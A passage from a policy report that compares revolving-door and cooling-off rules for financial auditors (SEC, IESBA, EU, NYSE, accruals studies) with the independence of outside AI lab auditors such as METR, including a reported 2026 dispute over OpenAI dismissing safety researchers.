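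A former lab employee who becomes an auditor doesn't create this risk when she joins, because the secrets she brings are about the lab, but if she later goes back, she takes the auditor's secrets with her. An audit organisation could reduce the damage by replacing its secret tests whenever someone who knew them leaves for a lab. OpenAI will learn something about its embedded assessors' plans even without hiring any of them, because assessors such as Transluce have to ask it for each additional model or document.

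### What the evidence from AI can show

Nobody seems to have done a study like these for AI auditors. Barnes, Leung, Irving and Cunningham all moved from labs to organisations that examine labs, but their careers don't show whether any of them was lenient or strict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among SEC reviewers, researchers would need about 140 known flaws that former insiders had looked for and another 140 that outsiders had looked for. The public record of AI audits contains far fewer.

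A dispute at OpenAI offers some indirect evidence about what labs reward. Around early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's team.

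Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

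Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

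OpenAI rejected this version of events. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including the one about embedding outside auditors.

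Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published what the researchers did and, according to Korbak, put nothing in writing. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the matter believed the researchers, but he accepts that OpenAI could have good legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a narrow agreement with METR in November. Zvi also quotes Balesni, who recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access in his last week.

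If the researchers' account is correct, an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI has some reason to think the company values people who keep auditors at a distance, which makes the leniency prediction more plausible. If OpenAI's account is correct, it was enforcing the kind of confidentiality that the PCAOB needed from its own staff. The direction of the alleged leak also matters, because KPMG used its inspector's secrets to pass inspections, whereas information passed from a lab's staff to an auditor would be more likely to improve the audit than to spoil it, even if it broke the lab's rules.

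Neither account suggests that METR went easy on OpenAI. But the dismissals could affect later audits, because an auditor depends on what employees are willing to tell her. They may trust a former colleague most, but after October they may be afraid to speak even to her.

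## What happened when financial auditors joined their clients

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts and reporting profits it had not made. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts for years. Several of Enron's senior finance staff, including chief accounting officer Richard Causey, had worked at Andersen.

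*The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2002) points to a similar scandal at Waste Management, another Andersen client. Until the company had to correct its accounts, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in its history had come from Andersen. Congress responded to such scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted these hires.

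Scandals are poor evidence, though, because companies that hired from their auditor and kept honest books rarely make the news. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron, which gave it another reason to be lenient. And a former Andersen employee, Enron vice-president Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the accounts in August 2001. To find out whether these hires did any harm, researchers had to compare companies that made them with companies that didn't.

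### Why the move worried regulators

In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then set independence rules for American auditors, explained that an auditor who becomes a client's finance executive knows which accounts her old firm checks closely and which it only samples. If she wanted to inflate profits, she could put the doubtful figures where the firm was unlikely to look.

Her former colleagues may also be reluctant to challenge her, particularly if she used to be their boss. Geiger and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Parlin and Bartlett, in which auditors planned the audit of an invented company. The auditors set a higher minimum size for errors worth pursuing when the company's controller, who runs its accounting department, was a former colleague who had managed the previous audit.

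An auditor who hopes for a job with the client may go easy on it before she leaves. *Investor perceptions of the earnings quality consequences of hiring an affiliated auditor* (Baber, Krishnan and Zhang, 2014) describes the case of Jack Atchison, who led the audit of Lincoln Savings and Loan for the firm Arthur Young. He wrote several letters to banking regulators and senators vigorously supporting Lincoln, and later became a senior vice-president at its parent company. After Lincoln failed, critics at the congressional hearings accused him of acting as its advocate.

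Moves from audit firms to their clients have long been common. In a 1978 study, Imhoff surveyed 258 people who had resigned from audit firms within a single year. Of these, 53 had joined a client, and 42 of the 53 had worked on that client's audit.

### How researchers measure a lenient audit

Outsiders can't watch an audit, so researchers look for signs of leniency in the published accounts. Most of them use abnormal accruals, which the studies of audit tenure described earlier called unexpected accruals. These are the part of the difference between a company's profit and the cash it takes in that normal business activity doesn't explain. Much of the difference is normal, because a growing company has more customers who haven't paid yet, and a company with a lot of machinery records wear and tear that costs it no cash that year.

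To estimate them, researchers fit an equation to companies in the same industry. A common version, the modified Jones model, is roughly

accruals / *A* = *a* × (1 / *A*) + *b* × (Δ*R* − Δ*U*) / *A* + *c* × *P* / *A* + *e*

Here *A* is the company's total assets at the start of the year, Δ*R* is the change in its revenue, Δ*U* is the change in what customers owe it, and *P* is the value of its property and equipment. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* come from the industry data. The remainder, *e*, is the abnormal accrual as a share of assets.

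Suppose a company starts the year with assets of $100 million. It reports a profit of $10 million but takes in $4 million in cash from its operations, so its accruals are $6 million. Its revenue growth, minus the growth in customers' unpaid bills, is $30 million, and it owns $40 million of property and equipment. If *b* is 0.2, *c* is −0.05 and the first term is small enough to ignore, the expected accruals are 0.2 × 30 − 0.05 × 40 = $4 million. The abnormal accrual is therefore $2 million, or 2% of assets.

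That $2 million might come from an executive who knowingly overstated how likely customers were to pay, or from an unusually large order in December. Researchers can't distinguish these causes with the model, so they compare averages across many companies.

Researchers can average companies' accruals with or without the sign. If one company is at +2% and another is at −2%, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 2%. The signed average shows whether companies tend to push profits up. The absolute average can be useful because executives sometimes push profits down, hiding them in a good year to use in a bad one.

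A second measure is how often companies get a clean opinion, an audit report with no reservations. An auditor that doubts a company will survive another year should say so in its report. If companies that employ the auditor's former staff get clean opinions more often than similar companies do, the auditor may be too lenient with them.

Researchers also count companies that just meet analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and a company with 50 million shares is heading for $0.99, it needs another $500,000 of profit to meet the forecast, which an executive could produce by slightly changing an accounting estimate. A company can also meet a forecast honestly, but when an unusually large proportion of a group just meets its forecasts, some of those companies have probably adjusted their figures.

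### The main studies

*Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) has the most worrying results. It examined companies in 1998 and 1999 that had a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director. After controls for other likely causes, these companies had larger signed and absolute abnormal accruals than other companies. They were also more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts. Baber and colleagues report that the companies with former partners had average abnormal accruals of 2.8% of assets when signed and 11.4% when absolute. At the company in the example, 2.8% would be $2.8 million of additional profit.

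Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies with an executive who used to work for their audit firm were significantly more likely to get clean audit opinions. In 71.3% of these cases, an auditor had gone to work for a client. In the rest, the company had hired an audit firm where one of its executives used to work, and those companies were also more likely to get clean opinions.

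An executive who brings in her old firm may never have worked on an audit of her present company, so she wouldn't know the audit plan. Lennox's result therefore suggests a cause other than inside knowledge, perhaps trust. Alternatively, companies may choose an executive's old firm because they expect it to be friendly. Lennox also found that executives with a tie to the auditor were less likely to leave after a clean opinion, which suggests that companies valued the tie.

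Dowdell and Krishnan (2004) compared chief financial officers who came from the company's own auditor with other new hires. *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results: signed accruals were higher at companies that had hired from their auditor, but absolute accruals were no different. This could mean these companies pushed profits up more often without making larger adjustments overall.

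Geiger, North and O'Connell reached opposite conclusions in two versions of the same study. In December 2002 Geiger sent a draft to the SEC, which was writing rules to apply the new law, and said the findings "support limiting this employment activity". The draft compared 116 companies that had hired a senior finance executive directly from their audit firm between 1989 and 1999 with 116 similar companies that had hired from outside auditing and 73 that had hired from a different audit firm. Average absolute abnormal accruals, as a share of assets, were as follows.

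| Where the executive came from | Year before the hire | Year of the hire | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit firm | 11.2% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Outside auditing | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Another audit firm | 10.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

The three groups' accruals differed significantly only in the year of the hire. Accruals hardly changed that year at the companies that hired from their own auditor, and the gap opened because they fell at the other companies. The draft nevertheless treats the gap as evidence that the former auditors were manipulating profits.

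A fall of this kind may be normal. Geiger and North (2006), in *Does hiring a new CFO change things?*, examined 712 companies that had appointed a new chief financial officer, and Baber and colleagues cite the study as showing that accounting quality generally improves after such an appointment. If so, the former auditors in the 2002 draft didn't make the accounts worse, but they didn't bring the usual improvement until a year later.

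The published version, *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005), added a third comparison group of companies that had kept their existing finance executives. It found that accruals increased no more around the hiring of a former auditor than in any of the three groups, and concluded that the results generally did not support regulators' concerns. According to Bird and colleagues, this version tested changes in absolute accruals, whereas the draft mainly compared levels. A change is a noisier measure than a level because it contains the errors of both years, which may be why the effect disappeared.

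Neither version could have reliably detected a modest effect. With 116 companies in each group and accruals as variable as those in the draft, a comparison of levels would have an 80% chance of finding a gap only if the true gap was at least about 3.4% of assets. At the company in the example, this would be $3.4 million, or a third of its reported profit. A study of this size could therefore miss serious damage done by a former auditor to a company's accounts.

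### What shareholders thought

Geiger, Lennox and North (2007) studied how the stock market reacted when companies announced the appointment of 3,176 new accounting and finance officers between January 1985 and July 2002. Only 193 of the officers came directly from the company's own auditor. The share prices of the companies that hired those 193 rose by 1.2% more than expected on average, compared with 0.2% across the whole sample. For smaller companies the figure was 2.2%. These figures come from a summary by Lennox's university in Hong Kong, HKUST (2011).

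The researchers also found that the SEC took action over seriously misleading accounts at 0.5% of the companies that had hired from their auditor and 3.1% of the others. Geiger, Lennox and North concluded that the restriction in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have been unnecessary.

The 0.5% enforcement rate reflects a single case among 193 companies. At the higher rate, there would have been about six. If both groups had the same rate, there would be roughly a 2% chance of seeing one case or none among the 193, so the difference probably wasn't luck. But the same researchers found that companies that hired from their auditor were younger and more profitable and had more room to grow, and profitable companies have less reason to fake their profits. The SEC can also act only on frauds that come to light, and an executive who knows how auditors work might be good at hiding one.

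A rise in the share price is an odd test of whether a hire harms audits. Shareholders may simply have been pleased that the company had hired someone who already knew its systems. They might even welcome an executive who could get a lenient audit, as long as the leniency went undetected.

Baber and colleagues tried to measure trust in the accounts more directly. When a company announces higher profits than analysts expected, its share price normally rises, and it rises more when investors believe the figures. The researchers found that prices responded less to such surprises after a company had hired a finance executive from its auditor. They found no such decline after other hires. Their sample included only 62 hires from the company's own auditor, and at least 24 of these people had worked on the audit or in the same office as the audit team.

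Baber and colleagues also examined the quality of the accounts and concluded that only investors' perceptions had changed. The hires damaged independence in appearance, with no sign of harm to independence in fact. This is compatible with the rise in share prices, because investors can expect a new executive to help the company and still trust its profit figures less.

### Seniority

Tepalagul and Lin reviewed research on auditor independence published in nine leading journals between 1976 and 2013, and described the evidence as mixed in their abstract. A 2008 Cato Institute article suggested that the effect of hiring a former auditor depends partly on whether she had been a partner at the audit firm and partly on how long ago she left.

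Bird and colleagues provide the best evidence on seniority. They collected the career histories of more than 63,000 former auditors who held accounting jobs below executive level at large American companies between 2009 and 2013. On average, 22.7% of a company's former auditors came from its current audit firm. Comparing former auditors with each other mostly removes differences in accounting skill.

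Companies with a larger share of former auditors had better accounts. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a fall of 5.5 percentage points in the probability of a material misstatement, from an average of 16.7%. Absolute abnormal accruals fell by 0.4% of assets. The association was clearest for the most junior staff, such as accounting analysts. A larger share among middle managers was associated only with fewer misstatements, while a larger share among senior managers was associated with slightly lower accruals and no significant change in misstatements.

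Bird and colleagues suggest that junior staff might help because they know what the auditors will ask for and can have it ready. They may also speak more frankly to people from their old firm, and take more care with their work because they would be embarrassed if former colleagues found a mistake. In FEI Daily's *Auditors can still be your friend with benefits*, Bird said "it's only at the higher level you can manipulate things".

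This fits the findings of Menon and Williams, who studied former partners in very senior jobs. It also fits an experiment described in CPA Practice Advisor (2018), in which auditors were more likely to agree with a chief financial officer who had been a partner at their firm. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of reduced scepticism, but their results also suggested the auditors found a former partner more credible. That may be partly reasonable, since a former partner probably knows the accounting rules better than most executives.

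But seniority can't explain everything, because Bird and colleagues also found lower abnormal accruals at companies whose chief financial officer had worked for the company's auditor, as 8.3% of the chief financial officers they checked had. They speculate that tougher regulation after 2002 had made auditors more careful with such clients. If so, the harm that Menon and Williams found in 1998 and 1999 may have depended on weak regulatory oversight at the time.

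### Time since leaving

Bird and colleagues point out that studies of executives who had worked for the auditor at any time generally find worse audits, while studies restricted to people who had left within the past year mostly find no effect. This is surprising because someone hired straight from the audit team should pose the greatest risk, since her knowledge is fresh and her friends are still on the job.

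Small samples could account for some of this. Researchers can find far more executives who once worked for the auditor than executives who arrived in the past year, so a study of recent arrivals is more likely to miss a real effect. Auditors may also be more skeptical just after a colleague leaves for a client, and less so after a few years. Or it may take time for an executive to make questionable decisions that the auditors could overlook.

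The Cato Institute article, however, cites Dowdell and Krishnan as finding that the length of the gap between the two jobs did matter. In the 2002 draft, the effect appeared in the first year and was gone by the second. Together, these findings make time a much less convincing explanation than seniority.

### Companies and auditors choose each other

Companies and auditors both choose these moves, and their choices could bias the results in either direction. Fast-growing companies often have unusual accruals for innocent reasons and seem more likely to hire from their auditor, which could make honest former auditors look like manipulators. An auditor has also seen the client's books and would probably turn down a job at a company she expected to fail. This could produce the extra clean opinions that Lennox found, even if the audit firms were not lenient.

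Skill could matter as well. *How important is it for CFOs or other top corporate executives*, an article on CFO.com, describes a study of 3,252 public companies, about 12% of which had a top executive who had been a partner or manager at an accounting firm. The researchers wrote that audit fees didn't reflect an increased risk, and thought that auditors were paying more attention to the advantages of dealing with a competent accountant. Someone who understands accounting well can manipulate it well, whichever firm trained her. But in the 2002 draft, companies that hired from another audit firm had the lowest accruals, so skill alone doesn't explain that result.

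Bird and colleagues tested for selection by looking at companies that changed auditors. If accountants had just gone to work for clients with good accounts, a company with many former Deloitte staff should still have had good accounts after it replaced Deloitte with KPMG. Instead, the link between good accounts and the old auditor's former staff stopped being significant after the switch, and a weak link appeared with the new auditor's former staff. This suggests that the benefit came from the relationship between the former staff and the people auditing them. However, few companies switched, and those that did may have been changing other things as well.

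### What carries over to AI

These studies apply most directly to labs that hire auditors. If a METR researcher joined OpenAI and took charge of deciding which records outside assessors could see, she would be in much the same position as an audit partner who becomes a client's chief financial officer. METR's staff might trust her explanation of why some records were unavailable, and she would know which gaps they were likely to notice. The accounting evidence suggests that this is a risk, though it doesn't show that such people usually do harm.

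If she took a more junior job, she might well improve audits. When OpenAI's staff picked the first transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, a former evaluator would have been more likely to realise that the investigators needed a broader sample.

But the encouraging results for junior staff may be weaker in AI. Bird and colleagues expected junior accountants to have little reason to manipulate profits, partly because they receive less of their pay in share options than executives do. Fairly junior researchers at a frontier lab can own valuable shares. They may also influence an audit more than an accounting analyst does, because one engineer can be the only person who understands a particular monitoring system.

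Friendships could also matter more in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of employees, and most people who leave it have never met the team that audits their new employer. METR is so small that if one of its staff joined a lab, nearly all the colleagues who might audit that lab would know her.

Lennox's finding about executives who bring in their old audit firm is also relevant, because labs choose most of their outside assessors. A lab executive who used to work for an evaluator could recommend it for the next assessment, either because it does good work or because she expects it to be sympathetic. Outsiders would struggle to tell which.

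The studies are much less informative about lab staff who become auditors, because none of them follows a person who left a company to work for its auditor. Two of the regulators' three worries also mostly don't apply. A former OpenAI engineer who joins METR can't use METR's methods against it unless she returns to OpenAI, and she couldn't have gone easy on OpenAI while she worked there because she wasn't its auditor.

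Both moves involve familiarity and deference. An auditor who questions a former partner of her own firm and a former OpenAI engineer who questions her old manager are both dealing with someone they used to look up to. The experiments by Parlin and Bartlett and in CPA Practice Advisor are therefore more useful than the studies of accruals, because they tested how auditors respond to a former colleague. But in those experiments the client's executive had changed jobs and the auditors hadn't. If the former OpenAI engineer had been a manager there, deference could work in her favour, because people who once reported to her might answer her questions more fully. The SEC's accountants remain a better guide to whether she would be lenient.

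AI researchers couldn't currently repeat the accounting studies, even if many more people moved between labs and evaluators. Listed companies publish accounts in a standard form, so researchers can calculate abnormal accruals for hundreds of them without access to internal records. AI audits don't produce comparable data. Evaluators don't issue a standard opinion, so nobody can count how many labs received a clean one, and a lab's safety score depends on which test the evaluator chose.

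Public companies have to correct material errors in their accounts, and researchers can look up the corrections. The closest equivalent in AI auditing would be a safety finding that later turned out to be wrong. When a model that passed an audit misbehaves months later, it is often unclear whether the auditors missed something, never had the chance to look for it, or tested an earlier version without the problem. To separate these cases, auditors would have to record what they examined and which version of the model they had, along with who on the team had worked at the lab.

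## Cooling-off periods: the rules, their effects and their cost in AI

Accountants have worked under cooling-off rules for more than twenty years, and those rules offer several models for AI auditors. Most make an auditor wait before joining a client. When someone moves from a client to its auditor, regulators mostly set no fixed wait and ask whether she would be checking accounts from her own time at the company.

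### Auditors who join their clients

In the United States, Section 206 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* bars an audit firm from auditing a company if one of the firm's former employees is now the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or controller, or holds an equivalent post. The bar applies if that person took part in the company's audit "in any capacity" during the year before the current audit began. The former auditor can still take the job at any time, but if the rule applies, the company has to find another audit firm.

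The SEC's *§ 210.2–01* (2021), usually called Rule 2-01, fills in the details. It widens the list of posts to include anyone who can influence the financial statements, such as directors, the treasurer and the head of internal audit. It also makes some exceptions. Apart from the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead partner's work, people who spent ten hours or less on the audit don't count. Nor do people who arrived through an unplanned merger, or emergency hires that the company's audit committee considers good for investors. (An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's auditor.)

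Under the SEC's rule, a new executive must have stayed off the company's audit for the whole year before the start of the audit that covers her hiring date. Each audit officially starts the day after the company files its previous annual report. Suppose a company's financial year matches the calendar year and it always files its report on 1 March. An auditor who last worked on its accounts in February 2025 could become its controller in May 2026, because the 2026 audit started on 2 March 2026 and she did no audit work for the company in the year before that. If she had stayed on the audit until April 2025, she would have to wait until 2027. The one-year rule can therefore require a wait of nearly two years.

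In Europe the restriction applies to the individual auditor. Article 22a of the European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), added in 2014, covers key management posts at the client and seats on its audit committee or supervisory board. The main partners on an audit must wait at least one year before taking such a post, or at least two if the client is a public-interest entity, usually a listed company, bank or insurer. Other staff must wait at least one year only if they are personally approved as statutory auditors, so a junior without that approval can join the client immediately.

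In March 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an auditor takes up a post when she agrees the contract, not when she starts work, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *European Union* (2021). She therefore can't accept a job on her last day on the audit and start it two years later, but the client could still informally promise her one.

The accountants' international code of ethics, published by IESBA (2025), covers key audit partners who take senior finance posts at public-interest clients. The partner's old firm stays independent only if, since she left, the client has published audited accounts covering at least twelve months and she was not on the team that audited them.

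Cooling-off periods cannot undo any leniency an auditor showed while she was hoping for a job with the client. IESBA therefore also requires firms to have policies that make audit staff report when they start job negotiations with a client. The SEC expects the same of firms that audit more than 500 public companies. These firms must take the person off the audit at once and promptly review her work on it. AI auditors could adopt the same policies now at very little cost.

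Auditors who stay at their firm have cooling-off periods too. The SEC lets a lead partner serve a client for five years in a row, then requires five years away. IESBA allows seven years, then also requires five away. Oddly, a partner who has only audited a company must stay away for five years, while one who wants to run its finances usually waits one or two.

### The three-year rule for directors

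NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) requires most companies on the New York Stock Exchange to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee made up entirely of them. A director doesn't qualify as independent if, in the past three years, she worked for the company, or worked for its audit firm and personally took part in the company's audit. She can still sit on the board, but not on the audit committee.

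The part about former employees is quite close to the case of lab staff who become auditors, because it covers people who want to oversee a company they used to work for. It also sets the longest wait of any rule here for people who move between a company and its overseer.

The NYSE's three-year cooling-off period looks more like a compromise than a measurement of how long loyalty lasts. According to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*, the exchange proposed five years in April 2003 and later shortened the period to three. It also narrowed the rule on auditors. Mondaq (2004) describes an early version that covered anyone who had worked for the company's present or former auditor, even someone who had never seen the company's books.

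### People who move from a client to its auditor

Under the SEC rule, an employee can leave a company and immediately join its audit firm. But the firm stops being independent if any former employee, whatever her job was, takes part in an audit of a period when she worked at the company, or is in a position to influence one.

Suppose a controller leaves her company for its audit firm on 30 December 2025. She must stay off the audit of the 2025 accounts, which the firm will finish within a few months, but she can work on the 2026 audit as soon as it starts. If she leaves on 2 January 2026 instead, she has worked at the company for two days of 2026, so she must also stay off the 2026 audit, until early 2027.

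Section 522 of IESBA's code has a narrower ban. It keeps people off the audit team if they were directors or officers during the period under audit, or had significant influence over the accounts. The code also covers people who left before that period. If the controller left on 30 December, the 2026 accounts may still depend on an estimate she made in 2025, and she would be judging her own decision. The firm has to consider her old position, how long ago she left and what she would do on the audit. One possible safeguard is to have a colleague review her work.

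Internal auditors check the company they work for, and many of them come from its other departments. The Institute of Internal Auditors released its new *Global Internal Audit Standards* in January 2024, and Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* gives January 2025 as their effective date. Under these standards, an internal auditor is presumed not to be objective about an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. A payroll manager who moved to internal audit in June could audit the purchasing department immediately, but she could not audit payroll until the following June.

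### Fixed waits and bars tied to the work

It makes sense to have different rules for the two directions. When an auditor joins a client, regulators worry about her friends at the audit firm and her knowledge of its plans, both of which matter less as time passes. There is no past work to keep her away from, because she didn't prepare the client's old accounts. Someone who joins an audit firm from a client may have prepared the accounts under audit. Barring that person from auditing those accounts deals with this directly, and the rule is easy to apply because every set of accounts covers a definite period.

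Cooling-off rules based on financial years are hard to apply to AI models, because work on one model can span several years. A lab might design its sabotage tests in 2024, choose the training data in 2025 and train the model in 2026. If a researcher left at the end of 2025, it is unclear whether an audit of that model covers her time at the lab. Auditors would do better to list the parts of the system and ask who worked on each, much as the internal auditors' rule separates payroll from purchasing. But a researcher should be barred from auditing any part she worked on until the lab replaces it. If the lab still uses her sabotage tests after three years, she still shouldn't judge them.

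The choice of rule matters a lot for someone like Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. He could have audited OpenAI from September 2026 under a one-year wait, but not until September 2027 under a two-year wait. The SEC's approach would bar him from auditing anything OpenAI did before he left, even in departments he never dealt with. IESBA's ban would affect him only if he had significant influence over the work being audited. IESBA's narrower rule seems better for an economist.

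Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for people moving from labs to auditors and for people moving from auditors to labs. For people who come from labs, this would be stricter than what the SEC or IESBA requires of accountants who come from clients. Supporters could reply that New York Stock Exchange rules make former employees wait three years. They could also argue that it is harder to keep a former lab employee from auditing her own work than it is with an accountant, because a lab's work isn't divided into annual reports.

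When people move from auditors to labs, it also matters whether the rule penalises the audit firm or the individual. Section 206 bars the firm from the audit. In AI, this would let a lab easily get rid of an auditor it disliked. If OpenAI hired one senior researcher from METR's team, METR would have to stop auditing OpenAI for a year. A listed company that did this would still need an auditor by law, but OpenAI's assessments are voluntary. The European approach of restricting the individual avoids this problem, but someone has to enforce it, and AI evaluators have no professional licence that could be revoked.

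Making auditors wait before they can join a lab would probably also reduce the number of people who become auditors. A lab researcher considering two years at METR might decide against it if she couldn't return to a lab for a year afterwards. METR works with most of the leading labs, so a ban on joining any company she had audited could exclude her from most of the jobs she is qualified for.

### Do the waits improve audits?

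The best-known studies of the three-year rule look at former audit partners on audit committees. Naiker and Sharma (2009) found that companies with a former partner on the committee were less likely to report weaknesses in their internal controls, the checks that keep errors out of the accounts, whether the partner came from the company's own auditor or a different audit firm. Naiker, Sharma and Sharma (2013) tested the fear that former partners would steer consulting work to their old firm, and found no sign that companies with such partners on the committee bought more of it.

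Both studies suggest that the three-year rule may keep useful people off audit committees. Former partners seemed to help regardless of which firm they came from, which suggests that the benefit came from expertise rather than friendship. But a company may report few weaknesses because its controls are good or because nobody looked hard, and an auditor might hesitate to press a committee that includes a former partner of the firm. Companies with good controls may also find it easier to recruit former partners. And once the rule was in force, most former partners would already have waited three years before joining, so the studies offer little evidence about people who come straight from the audit.

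The effect of Section 206 is even harder to isolate. Most studies of auditors who joined their clients, including the one by Geiger, Lennox and North, used appointments from before the law and so couldn't test it. Comparing audits from before and after 2002 wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the same act also banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, limited lead partners to five years, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts.

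A successful ban is also hard to test because it removes the cases researchers want to study. They could instead check whether accounts improved more after 2002 at companies that used to hire finance executives from their audit team than at companies that had always hired elsewhere. They could also compare companies in Europe, where the wait is two years for public-interest entities and one year for other companies. But these are very different kinds of company, and the EU introduced the current waits as part of a much larger reform. The European Union's *Study on the Audit Directive* lists four aims for that reform, including more transparency for investors.

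The evidence is therefore of little help in choosing between a one-, two- or three-year cooling-off period for AI auditors. The SEC's accountants are a better guide. They were most lenient toward their old firms in the first three to five years, so a one-year wait would probably end long before an AI auditor's leniency faded.

### What a wait would do to a pool of 60 people

How much a cooling-off period shrinks the pool of auditors depends mostly on whether it covers one lab or all of them. Suppose 60 people in the world are qualified to audit a frontier lab, and 45 of them have each worked at exactly one of five labs. Of these 45, 15 left in the past year, 15 in the year before, and 15 earlier, with each group spread evenly across the five labs. These numbers are invented, but given how small METR is, the real field may not be much bigger.

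| Who may not take part in an audit | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who left that lab in the past year | 3 | 57 |
| Anyone who left that lab in the past two years | 6 | 54 |
| Anyone who ever worked at that lab | 9 | 51 |
| Anyone who left any lab in the past year | 15 | 45 |
| Anyone who left any lab in the past two years | 30 | 30 |
| Anyone who ever worked at any lab | 45 | 15 |

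Barring people from auditing their own former lab removes few auditors. Even a permanent bar leaves 51 of the 60 people in the pool for each audit, and everyone it removes can still audit the other four labs. A two-year bar on auditing any lab halves the pool, removing 30 people from each audit. Of those 30, 24 never worked at the lab being audited, so they have no work there to defend and probably fewer friends there.

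Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. If all five labs hosted a team of that size at once, the teams would need all 30 people. Nobody could be ill or busy, and each team would have to find the right mix of skills among the people not already on another team.

Specialists would run out sooner. Suppose only six of the 60 know how to assess a lab's monitoring, and three of the six left labs in the past two years. A two-year bar on auditing any lab would leave three specialists for all five labs. If the bar covered only their former lab, the worst case would be that all three had left the same lab. Audits of that lab could then draw on only three specialists, but audits of the other four could still draw on all six.

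Departures are also uneven across labs, as OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024 showed. If nine of the past year's 15 leavers came from one lab, a one-year bar would remove nine people from audits of that lab, instead of the three it would remove if departures were even. Outsiders would probably especially want to audit a lab that lost so many safety staff in a year.

The table also does not show the loss of quality. A one-year bar removes only three people, or 5% of the pool, but they are the only ones in it who have worked at that lab within the past year. A two-year bar would have kept Beth Barnes from testing GPT-4, and a one-year bar might have too.

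Some people would take another job rather than wait out a cooling-off period. If a third of the 15 who leave labs each year did so, the field would lose five potential auditors a year, perhaps for good. A rule that barred them only from auditing their former lab would be much less likely to have this effect, because they could audit other labs in the meantime.

Accountants have also had to deal with small pools of qualified people, and their rules allow exceptions to partner rotation if an outside body is involved. IESBA lets a partner stay on an audit beyond seven years if her firm has too few people with the right expertise, but only if an independent regulator has granted an exemption and set conditions, such as a time limit or regular outside review. The SEC exempts very small firms from rotation if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the relevant audits at least every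 three years. An AI auditor that wanted to use a recent lab employee could similarly ask another evaluator to check her work, at least until a regulator exists.

### What she would still know afterwards

A former employee's knowledge goes out of date during a cooling-off period. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June. At that pace, someone who waited a year would miss at least three new leading models.

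Some things change more slowly. For a rough comparison, suppose that half of what she knows about particular systems goes out of date every eight months, or every two models, and that the lab replaces half of her own past work in the same time because it is part of those systems. Half of what she knows about how the lab makes decisions might go out of date every three years. Her loyalty to the lab might halve every four years, which is a guess based on the SEC's accountants.

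| | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of particular systems | 35% | 13% |
| Her own work still in use | 35% | 13% |
| Knowledge of how the lab makes decisions | 79% | 63% |
| Loyalty to former colleagues | 84% | 71% |

If these guesses are roughly right, a one-year wait removes about two-thirds of her knowledge of particular systems but only a sixth of her loyalty. It also greatly reduces the self-review threat, but barring her from judging her own work would remove that threat completely and let her use the rest of her knowledge from her first day.

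The case for waiting is stronger if loyalty fades faster than this. The SEC's accountants were less lenient if they had worked somewhere else before joining the regulator, so a year in another job may weaken loyalty more than a year of waiting alone. Her friends may also leave the lab, since labs lose people quickly, and IESBA points out that the threat from an auditor's closeness to a manager shrinks when the manager leaves. An auditor could ask her which of her former colleagues worked on the system under audit and still work at the lab. Eight months may be long enough if her whole team has left, but two years may be too short if her best friend runs the monitoring.

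The clear advantage of a fixed wait is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can look up when a researcher left OpenAI, but only OpenAI and a few former colleagues know which rewards she designed. A one-year bar on auditing her old lab might therefore be worth having for independence in appearance, especially as it excludes so few potential auditors. The auditors could still interview her during that year, while her knowledge is fresh.

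### What a wait leaves untouched

Former lab staff would probably still share their lab's assumptions after any cooling-off period an auditing organisation would be willing to impose. Dutch financial supervisors identified with the financial sector just as much after many years in the job. Someone who spent the cooling-off period at another evaluator would probably hear much the same views there. When she later audited her old lab, she might see her former colleagues differently but still work from the same list of threat models.

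If a former lab employee might want her old job back in three years, a cooling-off period before she starts auditing leaves her with much the same reason to please the lab. Only a wait before she can return to the lab would help, and it would work mainly by making the job less attractive.

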